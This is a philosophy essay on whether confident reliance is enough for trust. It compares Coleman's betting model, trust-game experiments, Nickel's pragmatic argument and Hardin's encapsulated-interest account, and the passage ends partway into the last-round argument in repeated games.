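# Is Reliance Enough for Trust? Hardin, Baier and Jones on What Trust Adds

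## Relying on something and trusting someone

Trust is an attitude people take towards others they depend on, as a patient does towards a surgeon, a parent towards a babysitter, or a traveller towards a stranger giving directions. It lets people get help, advice and love from others who don't have to give them, but it also exposes them to loss when those others fail. Philosophers ask what trust is, when it is reasonable and why it is worth having. Simpson (2023) notes in *The Value of Trust* that moral philosophers' interest in these questions took off with a 1986 paper by Annette Baier.

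Much of the discussion since then rests on a distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. According to the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added. They disagree about what must be added, and some writers, many of them social scientists, think nothing is needed beyond reliance.

### What reliance is

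The usual definition of reliance comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, and Hieronymi (2008) adopts it in *The Reasons of Trust*. You rely on someone to do something when you work the supposition that they will do it into your plans. The definition also covers things other than people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives everyday examples. If you go out without a coat, you rely on the temperature not suddenly dropping by twenty degrees, and when you sit down, you rely on the chair. In the same sense, you rely on your brother if you have booked a van for Saturday because he agreed to help carry the piano. In each case, your plan goes wrong if your supposition about what will happen is false.

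Reliance in this sense does not require belief. A hiker with a flooded path behind her may cross a footbridge that she gives only an even chance of holding. She still relies on it, since her plan is to reach the other side. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, points out that circumstances can force us to rely on something in this way, whereas trust involves some willingness. Reliance is confident when you plan on the ice bearing your weight and also believe that it will. We also use the word "trust" for confident reliance, and Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word.

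You can also rely on a person's faults. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, the University of St Andrews' short account of the work of a philosopher who taught there, gives the example of a friend who cannot help spreading gossip. You can rely on her not to keep a secret, so if you want the whole office to know that you are leaving, you can tell her. If she keeps quiet for once, your plan fails, but you could hardly accuse her of breaking your trust.

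Philosophers mostly reserve "trust" for something narrower than our attitude to ice and chairs. This is partly a choice of vocabulary, and not everyone accepts it. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust inanimate objects such as ladders, and that this is a problem for the orthodox view. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a primitive stance that we take towards objects and surroundings as well as people, and so not as reliance with something added. Still, even someone who is happy to talk of trusting a ladder can see that this differs from trusting a person, and that the difference needs explaining.

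### Disappointment and betrayal

Hawley gives the example of a shelf that you rely on to support a vase. If the shelf gives way, you have good reason to be disappointed, but Hawley holds that it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by it.

If instead a friend agrees to look after the vase while you are abroad and then sells it, your loss is the same as before. You may also have been exactly as confident in your friend as you were in the shelf. But you now have a complaint against someone. You can resent what she did, ask for an apology and perhaps in time forgive her, none of which makes sense with the shelf. In Baier's widely repeated phrase, trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

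The word "betrayal" sounds too grand for most of daily life. If your friend had merely forgotten to bring the milk, nobody would call it betrayal, and Hieronymi concedes that philosophers use the term in a somewhat technical way. She holds that even in small things, disappointed trust differs from disappointed reliance. The contrast also concerns which reaction is fitting, not which reaction people happen to have. People swear at printers and kick flat tyres, but their anger doesn't show that the printer wronged them.

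It would be a mistake to conclude that we trust people and rely on things. We merely rely on people all the time, as Kant's neighbours did if, as the story goes, they set their clocks by his daily walk. So the line between trust and mere reliance runs somewhere through our dealings with people, and the shelf alone cannot show where. (Whether betrayal is even the right marker for it is a matter of dispute.)

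### Three distinctions

Trust, which is an attitude of the truster, is easily confused with trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted. Suppose a lodger arrives with excellent references, pays on the day for a year, and then disappears with the money his landlady gave him for the gas bill. She had good evidence for trusting him, but he was not trustworthy. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her trust was justified but not well-grounded, since well-grounded trust is trust in someone who really is trustworthy. The opposite mismatch is just as common. An honest new shop assistant whom the manager will not leave alone with the till is trustworthy but not trusted. Philosophers often approach trust by asking what a person would have to be like for trust in them to be well placed. This is sensible as long as one keeps the lodger's motives distinct from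 what the landlady thought of them.

Trust can also be three-place or two-place. Three-place trust links two people and a task, in the form "A trusts B to do X". You might trust your neighbour to water your plants while you are on holiday, but not to look after your daughter. Baier prefers to put a valued thing in the third place, so that A trusts B with C, as when you trust your neighbour with your plants. In two-place trust, A simply trusts B, with no particular task in mind. Reliance does not seem to have a two-place form. Simpson reports other philosophers' observation that "I trust her" is complete, while "I rely on her" leaves the listener waiting to hear what for.

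Most writers take the three-place form as basic and think trust in a person grows out of many particular instances. A minority think trust in a person comes first, arguing that nobody supposes love for a person is built up from loving them for particular things. In practice, the three-place form lets us say exactly what the truster was counting on when things went wrong. It also allows for the fact that people are competent at some things and not others. Simpson, for example, would trust a bus driver to drop him in the centre of town but not to advise him about money, and this is no criticism of the driver.

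The last distinction, between expecting that someone will do something and expecting it of them, matters most for what follows. Dormandy (2020) illustrates it in *Introduction*, an overview of the literature, with an example about washing dishes. One partner comes home late from work. She expects that the other will have washed the dishes, because he usually does when she works late, but she does not expect it of him, since strictly speaking it is her turn. The next night it is his turn, so she expects it of him, but she does not expect that he will do it, because he often forgets. The belief that he will wash the dishes is a predictive expectation. A normative expectation is holding that he ought to, so that leaving them is a fault in him and not only a surprise to her.

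You can expect that a shelf will hold the vase, but you cannot expect it of the shelf. (When we say that a shelf "ought to hold", we mean either that it probably will or that whoever put it up should have secured it better.) You can have both kinds of expectation about the friend. Several philosophers hold something close to the view that trust is confident reliance plus a normative expectation. However, you can have a normative expectation of someone you do not trust. You may hold that a habitual liar ought to tell you the truth, for example, and blame him when he does not. Dormandy sorts the existing theories into those on which prediction alone makes trust, those on which trust needs both kinds of expectation, and those on which the normative kind alone is enough.

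### The question, and four tests for an answer

When A trusts B to do something, A usually relies on B to do it, though you can trust a friend to keep secrets without ever having told her one. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* goes further and finds it puzzling that trust should involve reliance at all, since practical reasons can lead us to rely on someone but cannot lead us to trust them in the same way. The hiker's need to get across was a reason to rely on the bridge, but it did not make the bridge more deserving of confidence. Even if trust and reliance normally go together, is it enough for trust that A relies on B confidently? If not, what must we add?

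Two tenants both count on the caretaker to lock the front door at eleven, and both are almost certain that he will. One thinks he does it because he cares what happens to the people upstairs. The other has pointed a camera at the door and thinks he does it because of the camera. If trust is just confident reliance, the two tenants trust the caretaker equally. Anyone who thinks they don't has to explain the difference.

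Three such accounts have become standard. The political theorist Russell Hardin holds that to trust someone is to expect that it is in their own interest to take your interests into account. Baier holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, and not just on their habits, fears or self-interest. Karen Jones, a philosopher who began from Baier's view, describes trust as a partly emotional attitude of optimism about another person's good will and competence, together with the expectation that they will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Other philosophers explain what trust adds to reliance by something other than the trusted person's motives, such as the truster's stance or a commitment by the trusted person.

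It helps to settle in advance what a good account should do:

1. exclude reliance on objects, and reliance that rests on threats;
2. include ordinary trust in strangers, and the trust of small children;
3. explain why betrayal differs from disappointment;
4. make sense of why trust matters.

Requiring B to be a person excludes reliance on objects, but not reliance on people who act under threat. A kidnapper relies on the parents to pay, and may be very sure that they will, but he does not trust them. Simpson recounts Baier's list of those who depend on others without trusting them, which includes the comedian, the advertiser, the blackmailer and the terrorist. The same distinction applies to the person relied on. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he believes he would otherwise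 face legal sanctions. His behaviour is predictable, but many would say that it is merely reliable.

Cases involving strangers and children make a demanding definition of trust harder to defend. Faulkner's everyday examples of trust include following a stranger's directions and paying for goods that will arrive later. In neither case does the truster know much about the other party's motives, and an infant knows even less. Baier insisted, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that an account should not make trust depend on concepts or abilities that a child cannot reasonably be thought to have. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because the natural way to exclude the kidnapper is to add a condition about motives or obligations, and each addition makes it harder to see how a baby could trust its mother. The tests are not neutral, since those who think we do trust ladders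 will refuse to exclude objects, but they do show the drawbacks of each theory.

A definition of trust could include the words "and is open to betrayal". That would distinguish the friend from the shelf, but it would not explain why the friend's failure wrongs you and the shelf's does not. A proper explanation should also avoid implying that every failure by someone you trust is a betrayal. If a friend fails to meet your train because another car ran into hers, she has not betrayed you, even though you trusted her to be there.

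People who can trust others get far more done than people who must do everything themselves, so Simpson calls trust an "agency multiplier". He adds that it often works better than force or deceit. A person you have threatened stops cooperating as soon as she finds a way to escape the threat, and until then you have to pay someone to watch her. Simpson thinks trust matters for more than these benefits, which come from having reliable people around. Suppose you ask a passer-by the way to the station. She answers sincerely and correctly, and you thank her, then ask the woman next to her the same question. The first woman loses nothing when you ask again, but you have plainly slighted her. For Simpson this shows that trusting someone expresses respect for them, so withholding trust can express a lack of it. Someone who thinks confident reliance is enough for trust could answer that you slight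 her only by rating her as a poor source of directions.

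## The case that confident reliance is enough

Social scientists who treat trust as nothing more than reliance want to know when people will depend on one another, and for that purpose it may not matter what the truster thinks of the other person's motives. Dormandy calls their view the mere-predictive account and includes Russell Hardin among its supporters, although Hardin adds a condition about the other person's interests and, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) note, criticises people who equate trust with a gamble. The sociologist James Coleman did equate the two, and his version of the account, best known from *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), is the plainest.

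### Trust as a bet

Coleman had worked out the idea in an earlier paper, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), which includes a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephones the manager of the bank's Norwegian department. A shipyard in Amsterdam has repaired one of his ships and won't release it without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay will cost him at least £20,000. The manager has no contract with him and no time to draw one up, but within minutes he has arranged for a bank in Amsterdam to pay. Hambros will be better off for having trusted the shipowner if he repays the money, and worse off if he doesn't.

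For Coleman, the manager is in the position of someone deciding whether to place a bet. Only three things matter: the chance *p* that the other person will come through, the gain *G* if he does, and the loss *L* if he does not. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should go ahead when the odds of winning are greater than the ratio of the loss to the gain:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*)*G* gives the more familiar form, in which the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

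*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Solving for *p* gives *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*), which shows how sure the truster has to be. Hambros stood to lose £200,000. The manager needed to be more than 80 per cent sure of repayment if he thought the shipowner's future business was worth £50,000 to the bank, and more than 99 per cent sure if he thought it was worth only £2,000. Usually *p* is the hardest of the three to know, and Coleman thinks this is why merchant bankers put so much effort into gathering information about people.

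Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, uses a smaller example. If Francesca gives George $20, he can turn it into $80, which she could not do by herself. He then decides whether to give any of it back. Suppose he would return either $40 or nothing. Francesca stands to gain $20 or lose $20, so she should hand over the money if *p*, the probability that he returns the $40, is greater than one half. At *p* = 0.6, for example, her expected gain is $12 and her expected loss is $8. If George would return only $25, *p* would have to be above 0.8.

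This calculation does not include George's motives. In Nickel's version of the example, Francesca suspects that George regards her as an enemy and will repay her because he likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him, but on Coleman's account she does, as long as she thinks repayment is likely enough. Her beliefs about his motives, whether hostile or kind, matter only as evidence about *p*.

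Coleman's account can explain how the two tenants differ without denying that both trust the caretaker, though it can look too crude to do so. On this account, they trust him equally tonight to lock the front door, but they are prepared to rely on him in different circumstances. If the camera broke and the caretaker knew it, the tenant who installed it would lose confidence in him, while the tenant who believes in his good will would not. Good will, on this view, is an unusually good reason for confidence because its effect on his behavior doesn't depend on anyone watching.

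Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, raises two objections to Coleman. One is that Coleman treats trust as the act of putting something in another person's hands, but people can trust without doing so. Pope borrows an example from Simpson, in which a rich aunt promises to rescue her nephew if he falls on hard times. The nephew prospers and never needs her help, but he trusts her all along. Coleman's account needs only a small repair to handle this case, which is to define trust as a readiness to rely on someone, whether or not the occasion arises. Nickel already reads Coleman this way.

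Pope's other objection is that not every prediction about a person is a case of trust. Someone may predict that the farmers next door will get their hay in before the rain, but if none of her plans depend on it, it would be odd to say that she trusts them to. This is a good objection to the view that trust is just prediction, but not to the view that trust is confident reliance, because she isn't relying on the farmers.

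Critics could also object that Coleman's condition does not require any confidence, a problem I find harder to repair. Suppose a stranger asks you for $1 and promises to bring you $100 tomorrow. You would gain $99 or lose $1, so the bet is worth taking if *p* is greater than 1 per cent. You might take it while being almost certain that you will never see him again, and few people would call that trust. The formula determines when relying on someone is worthwhile, so anyone who holds that trust is *confident* reliance needs a separate minimum for *p*. According to Dormandy, the weakest requirement in the literature is a probability just above one half.

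### What the trust game measures

Francesca and George are playing a version of what economists call the trust game, or investment game. The standard version comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe 1995). Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender passes any part of her $10 to the receiver, and the experimenters triple whatever she passes. The receiver then returns as much or as little as he likes. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation, and the sender has no contract and cannot punish a receiver who keeps everything. If both players care only about their own money, and both know this, the receiver will return nothing, and the sender, expecting this, will send nothing.

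People did not behave like that, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent the whole $10. The average sender ended up about 50 cents worse off, but receivers varied widely. Of the 28 whose partners sent more than $1, 12 gave back $1 or nothing, while another 12 gave back more than their partners had sent.

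The experimenters then showed these results to 28 new pairs before they played. Although some receivers in the earlier group had been ungenerous, the new senders sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and this time made an average profit of $1.10. The change in what receivers gave back was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is weak evidence.

The main finding has held up well. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust* reports that the average sender in these games sent half of the starting money. It also reports results from representative samples in six rich countries, where senders sent 6 units out of 10 on average and only 5 per cent sent nothing. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount sent depends on some details of the experiment. For example, people send less to a simulated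 partner, and less in Africa than in North America.

None of this refutes Coleman, because the prediction that nobody will send money depends on the assumption that receivers are selfish and that senders know it. Coleman leaves *p* to the sender's judgement, and someone who thinks enough receivers are decent has good reason to send money. He also doesn't assume that people are selfish. As Nickel points out, Coleman allows rational people to count the social norms they have absorbed among their reasons.

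It is less clear that sending money shows trust, even by Coleman's standard. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, ran the game with students in Russia, South Africa and the United States, and asked the senders how much they expected to get back. Of those who sent something, 38 per cent expected to get back less than they had sent, 26 per cent expected to break even, and 36 per cent expected a profit. Most senders, then, did not think they were making a favourable bet in terms of money.

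The same students also played a game in which the experimenters again tripled whatever a player gave away, but the recipient could not return any of it. They gave away an average of 24 units out of 100, compared with 45 in the trust game, so part of what people send in the trust game is probably a gift. Ashraf and colleagues concluded that expectations of return explained most of the variation between senders, but that unconditional kindness also mattered.

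Keeping the money is just as hard to interpret. A sender might think the receiver will probably be fair and still dislike the gamble. Or the sender might mind being cheated by a person more than losing to chance, which economists call betrayal aversion.

The game also doesn't show why a sender expects a return. Francesca, with her theory about enemies, sends the same $20 as someone who thinks that George is kind. If trust is confident reliance, the sender's reason doesn't matter. If trust requires something more, the game measures only reliance, and the name "trust game" is misleading. So the experiments cannot settle which concept is right, and neither can experiments in which people play repeatedly with the same partner. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, an analysis of 68 such studies, found that the partner's rate of repayment had by far the most influence on how trust developed.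 Coleman would expect this, because repayment is evidence about *p*, but it could also be evidence of good will.

### The argument from explanation

A better argument for Coleman's concept starts from why social scientists need a concept of trust. Coleman says in *The Vision of Foundations of Social Theory* that his theory must use the combined actions of individuals to explain how social systems behave. His concept of trust helps it do this. The bank in Amsterdam paid out £200,000 for a shipowner it would not have trusted directly, because it trusted Hambros, and Hambros knew him. On a larger scale, this is partly why societies have bankers, brokers and other go-betweens.

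Coleman uses the same idea to explain a puzzle from his time in the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s. Every so often a graduate student's reputation among the professors would climb for no obvious reason and then crash. The professors had little contact with the students, so they relied on one another's opinions. One professor would repeat another's praise, and the professor who had first given it would take the repetition as independent confirmation. This went on until somebody saw work by the student that did not live up to the praise. We can follow this explanation without knowing whether any professor believed in any student's good will.

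Hardin suggested in his 2006 book *Trust* that this sort of usefulness should guide our choice of concept, and Nickel developed the suggestion into a full argument. Nickel proposes that an account of trust should show how trust arises from people's needs and interests, and how it then helps create and sustain cooperation and institutions. If trust did not connect people's needs to how they cooperate, it would be hard to see why anyone studying society should care about it.

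Francesca's reliance on George can lead either to cooperation or to the beginnings of an institution, and she need not think well of him. If he pays her back, they may do business again and soon have a regular arrangement. If he keeps the money, next time she will want a contract or a guarantor. Nickel calls accounts that limit the truster's motives or reasons "restrictive". They would leave her case out of the explanation of how cooperation and institutions arise.

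Nickel's main example, taken from the historian Francis Parkman, is a meeting in the late seventeenth century between the French explorer La Salle and the Illinois, a Native American people. La Salle's party rounded a point on a river and found about eighty dwellings on both banks. The men put down their paddles, picked up their weapons and let the current carry their eight canoes into the middle of the settlement. La Salle made no sign of friendship, in case the Illinois took it for fear. Two chiefs came forward holding out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that stood for peaceful intentions, while another man tried to stop the young warriors who were aiming arrows from the far bank. La Salle held up a calumet of his own. Soon the French were sitting in the camp, and their hosts were feeding them by hand.

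Each side was now relying on the other. The Illinois had let armed strangers into their camp, and the French were eating food that could have been poisoned. Suppose the meeting led to regular trade, or suppose it went badly and the two sides exchanged hostages or signed a treaty to make the next one safer. Coleman could explain either outcome by the trust each side had placed in the other and whether the other had honored it.

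According to Nickel, restrictive accounts face a dilemma. Someone who thinks that trust requires optimism about the other's good will could deny that the French and the Illinois trusted each other. But then trust plays no part in explaining what followed, even though cooperation seems to have begun much as it would have between people who thought well of each other. The alternative is to insist that the two sides were optimistic about each other's good will. Parkman describes no such optimism, and it would have been unreasonable, since a pipe is weak evidence about the character of people who were pointing weapons at you a few minutes ago. They had better, more calculating reasons to cooperate, since each side knew that the other belonged to a larger group that might retaliate, and that it might be useful to deal with them again.

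Baier's writings contain one reply to such arguments. She denies that meetings between strangers are typical cases of trust, since everybody starts life depending on a family. Nickel accepts that early experience shapes how adults trust, but he says new forms of cooperation still have to start somewhere. This can happen even within a family, as when relatives must divide a dead person's property without guidance from law or custom. He adds that Coleman's kind of view can count a baby's reliance on its parents as trust, so it covers the cases Baier cares most about.

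Another worry is that the broad concept explains nothing. If trust is whatever leads people to rely on each other, then "they relied on each other because they trusted each other" is about as informative as "food is whatever nourishes us". Nickel answers that the broad view is not meant as a definition of this kind. It leaves open what moves people to rely on one another, so that researchers can find out. This is a fair answer, but it means that in the La Salle case, fear of retaliation and hope of future dealings explain the reliance, and "trust" is little more than a label for them.

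I think the weakest step in the argument is the claim that motives make no difference to how cooperation develops, and that its defenders could avoid making it. Nickel supports the claim with examples, but they can also be read as evidence against it. If you rely on someone because he fears you, you have a reason to keep him afraid and may well want hostages, whereas hostages may be unnecessary and even insulting if you rely on his good will. If so, the two kinds of reliance tend to produce different institutions, and a concept that distinguished them would explain more than one that did not.

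The example also supports *confident* reliance less than it supports Coleman's bet, because neither the French nor the Illinois can have been very confident. Nickel reports that some psychologists and sociologists even use "confidence" for cases where people have a track record to go on, and "trust" for cases where they have to rely on each other without one.

### Other uses for the concept

Even if Nickel is right and calculating reliance explains cooperation as well as reliance on good will does, there could still be an important difference between them. An economist who studies how goods move around a city might count gifts, sales and thefts as transfers. That concept could serve her purposes very well without showing that a birthday present is merely a transfer.

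We use the concept of trust not only to explain cooperation but also to decide what we owe to people who are counting on us, and to say what was wrong with the way a friend treated us. A theory of trust arguably needs to mention that you slight a passer-by when you check their directions with someone else, while a theory of how cooperation arises may not. One could also follow Faulkner in distinguishing a predictive sense of "trust" from a richer one, in which case Coleman and his critics are partly talking about different things.

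Nickel considers whether social scientists might have the authority to settle the question. We defer to experts about some words. A patient who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh is mistaken, because doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints. But economists, biologists and philosophers disagree about trust, and Nickel thinks that trust, like democracy, is a political concept on which no group of experts has the final say.

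He is also unwilling to let philosophers settle the matter by intuition. The distinction between trusting and relying is less visible in some languages than in English. In Dutch, for example, *vertrouwen* can translate both verbs, and *betrouwbaarheid* can mean either reliability or trustworthiness. A philosopher may find it obvious that Francesca merely relies on George partly because English has separate words for trusting and relying.

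Nickel therefore does not consider his argument conclusive. He thinks we should use it, along with our ordinary intuitions, to judge theories of trust, and that, other things being equal, a theory with fewer restrictions on motives is better.

Nickel does not agree with Coleman, either. The explanatory test may favour a view he calls dependence-responsiveness, on which A trusts B when A expects B to become more likely to come through *because* A is depending on him. If Britta names Leif as a reference in a job application, she expects her reliance on him to influence what he does. Nickel wants to interpret this broadly, so that Leif might respond out of kindness or concern for his reputation, and even George's cunning might qualify. But he doubts that trust always involves this expectation, and the theory he prefers requires only a normative expectation that the other person will perform.

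Either condition adds something to confident reliance, and neither requires good will. Kant's neighbours could be certain about when he would take his daily walk, but they did not think that he would be more punctual because they set their clocks by him, or that he owed it to them to be on time.

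## Hardin: trust as encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin denies that Kant's neighbours trusted him to take his walk. He thinks they could have done so only if Kant had their interests at heart when he decided to go out, and Kant's reasons for walking had nothing to do with their clocks. Hardin agrees with the social scientists that trust is a kind of expectation, but he doesn't think every confident expectation about a person is trust. When you trust someone, you believe that your interests are part of his reason for doing what you expect.

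### An interest in someone else's interests

Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) gave the account its best-known form. A trusts B in some matter when A thinks it is in B's interest to take A's interests in that matter seriously. Because B wants their relationship to continue, B has a reason of their own to look after what A cares about. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest because B's interests contain A's.

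Suppose a café owner buys bread from the same baker every morning. One night the baker's oven breaks down, and he calls other bakeries until he finds one that can supply her. Their agreement doesn't require this, and she is asleep, so she hasn't asked him to. He does it because she needs bread by seven and he needs to keep her as a customer. Her interest in having bread has become one of his own, if only as a means to that end.

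Hardin's theory is less mercenary than the word "interest" suggests. The baker wants money, but Hardin allows that people also want to keep a relationship going out of love or friendship. In *Trust in Society*, Cook adds that B may identify with A so closely that A's welfare matters greatly to B. She thinks the definition therefore fits mothers and children, and people who are intimate with each other. It does not fit someone who helps A purely because it is the right thing to do, although Cook says many apparent cases of pure altruism look more like encapsulated interest on closer inspection.

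Hardin always treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. According to Cook, he thinks "A trusts B" makes little sense unless it is short for a list of things that A trusts B to do.

An advantage of the account is that it explains how two people can disagree about whether to trust someone without either being wrong. Suppose a baker keeps his best loaves for the café and sells yesterday's to tourists he will never see again. The café owner trusts him, and sensible tourists don't. Hardin (2004) points out in *Internet Capital* that if trustworthiness were a matter of good character, one side would have to be mistaken about the baker. On Hardin's account both are right, because the baker has a reason to look after the café owner's interests but no such reason to look after the tourists'.

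Hardin complains in the same essay that most theories of trust are mislabeled theories of trustworthiness. His own theory is also largely about trustworthiness, but he says explicitly how it relates to trust. To trust someone is to believe that he is trustworthy in the matter at hand, so the main task is to explain what would make him trustworthy.

### Confidence without trust

Hardin's account excludes many cases of confident reliance. If someone's interests merely happen to coincide with yours, or if he behaves well because he fears the law, Hardin says you have merely expectations about his behavior rather than trust in him.

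Suppose your neighbour clears the snow from a shared drive every morning so that he can get his car out. You want the drive clear too, and you may be completely sure of him. But he isn't doing it for you, so when he goes away for a week in January, he has no reason to wonder how you will get to work. A neighbour who wanted to stay on good terms with you might have asked someone else to clear it. You couldn't tell these two neighbours apart on most mornings, but you could as soon as their interests diverged from yours.

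To show how the law can produce confidence without trust, Hardin contrasts a marriage that coercive law holds together with one that affection holds together. Imagine a country that forbids divorce and sends deserting husbands to prison. A wife there may be very sure that her husband will come home tonight, and just as sure as a woman elsewhere whose husband could leave tomorrow but loves her. For Hardin, only the woman whose husband is free to go is trusting him to stay. (The wife in the strict country may trust her husband as well, if she thinks he would stay without the law. The law makes it harder for her to find out.)

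Hardin's most extreme case is someone who does your bidding at gunpoint. He says there is so little risk of disobedience that it would be pointless to speak of trust. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, defends Hardin with the same example and explanation. You know that your victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, and Farrell argues that this certainty makes trust irrelevant.

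Hardly anyone would disagree about the case, but the explanation is doubtful. Guns jam, and people with guns pointed at them sometimes run. A robber who thought there was one chance in five that the cashier would press the alarm might be running a serious risk, but he still wouldn't be trusting her. The explanation also has an odd consequence for friends. As you became surer of a friend over the years, you would trust her more and more, until you were completely sure and stopped trusting her. Hardin seems willing to accept something like this. Cook reports that if you were 100 per cent trustworthy, she would run no risk by leaving her valuables with you, and that Hardin would not comfortably classify this as trust.

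Hardin's own definition offers a better explanation. The cashier doesn't want her relationship with the robber to continue, and her concern for what he wants will end when he leaves. But this explanation works only if the definition mentions the relationship, and not every version does. In a later book with Cook and Margaret Levi, quoted by Woodruff (2008) in *Book review*, Hardin counted it as trust when one party believes that the other "has incentive to act in his or her interest" or has an incentive to take those interests to heart. The cashier has a strong incentive to act in the robber's interest. To exclude her case, Hardin has to require that B's incentive come from B's attachment to A or to the relationship, and not simply from what will happen to B if A is unhappy.

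### Where the interest comes from

The usual source is a relationship in which two people keep doing things for each other, and game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how this can keep even selfish people honest. Suppose you exchange parcels of goods with another trader every week, each of you posting yours before seeing what the other has sent. You can cooperate by sending good stock or cheat by sending rubbish. These are your payoffs for one week, and your partner's are the same with the roles reversed:

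| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

If you trade only once, you do better by cheating whatever your partner does. You get 5 instead of 3 if your partner is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner cheats. The same is true for your partner, so you both cheat and get 1 each, although you would each have got 3 if you had both been honest.

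Now suppose that the trade has no fixed end and that your partner never forgives. He sends good stock until you cheat him, and rubbish every week after that. Let *w* be the weight you give to next week compared with this week. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it will be low if you are impatient or if the trade may soon stop. A payoff two weeks away counts for *w*², and so on. If you always cooperate, your payoffs are worth

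3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

If you cheat now, you get 5 this week and 1 in every later week:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cheating gains you 2 this week and loses you 2 in every later week, so it is better than cooperating only if all the later weeks together matter less to you than this one, which is the case when *w* is below one half. If *w* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14, but if *w* is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

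The amount you could gain by cheating also matters. If you could get 21 by cheating your partner instead of 5, *w* would have to be at least (21 − 3) / (21 − 1), or 0.9. Hardin makes the same point without arithmetic in *Internet Capital*. He asks to whom you would sell your house if the buyer was to pay you a large sum every month for twenty years and no court would enforce the contract. Even a friend who has never let you down would have to value the relationship enormously before you could rely on them to keep paying.

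Reputation can give people some of the same incentive to cooperate that a long relationship does. Hardin describes early human groups of one or two hundred people, mostly extended families, whose members watched one another and badgered anyone who misbehaved. A person who cheated one member risked his dealings with all the others. In the game, the later weeks then include trade with everyone who hears what you did, so you lose more than 2 a week by cheating.

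Someone who loves you doesn't need to fear losing you to take your interests into account. In the game, however, your partner's only protection is the threat to stop cooperating, which looks uncomfortably like the threat of a legal penalty. Hardin can point out that you would lose the relationship itself, while a fine has nothing to do with the relationship. This difference is real but small when the partners are two hard-headed traders.

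Pope retells a fable of Aesop's that illustrates Hardin's view. An eagle proposes an alliance to a lion, who has no objection but wants a guarantee, because he can't trust as a friend someone who can fly away from the bargain whenever he pleases. A guarantee would make the lion safer, but on Hardin's account he would not trust the eagle unless he thought it wanted the alliance to last.

### Belief and choice

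Hardin treats trust as a belief, and people can't adopt beliefs at will. So the lion couldn't simply decide to trust the eagle, though he could choose whether to join the alliance. If someone offered you £1,000 to trust a man you had just met, you might lend the man your car, but the money would not be evidence that he was honest.

For the same reason, Hardin separates trust from the act of entrusting something to someone, which Coleman had treated as the same thing. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while suspecting that he will misuse it, hoping that being treated as responsible will make him more so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows other writers in calling this "therapeutic trust". On Hardin's view, the parents have entrusted the car to their son without yet trusting him with it.

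If trust is a belief, whether it is reasonable depends on what the truster knows. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, criticised accounts that start from an objective assessment of the risks and benefits of trusting someone, because real people can only use the knowledge they have. Some of this knowledge comes from long and close relationships, but a childhood among unreliable adults also leaves a person with beliefs about what people are like, which he may apply to every new acquaintance. Hardin notes that bad experiences can lower a person's trust and so make him miss chances of mutual gain. Such a person also misses chances to discover that he was wrong, because he can't learn who would have returned a loan if he never lends anything.

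This sort of ignorance can concern competence as much as motives. Hardin observes that most of us can't fully judge our doctors or lawyers, and that the students he taught often couldn't judge whether their teachers were any good, only how far the teachers had moved or entertained them. A doctor may be eager to keep you as a patient and still be bad at medicine, so encapsulated interest can be only part of what you count on when you trust her with your health.

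Hardin's theory explains well why a mother is trustworthy, since she identifies closely with her child. But a baby has no beliefs about its mother's interests, so if trust is the belief that someone's interests encapsulate one's own, it isn't clear how the baby can trust her. Hardin could say that early experience gives children the capacity for trust before they can exercise it. This is plausible, but it means giving up the claim that infants trust, which Baier thought any good account should preserve.

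### Last rounds and strangers

In the calculation about the two traders, nobody knew when the trade would end. Suppose instead that both know it will stop after ten weeks. In week ten there is no future trade to protect, so each does better by cheating. In week nine, both can foresee that the other will cheat in week ten whatever they do, so neither gains by behaving well, and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to week eight and every week before it, so two traders who would have cooperated for years if the end had been uncertain never cooperate at all.

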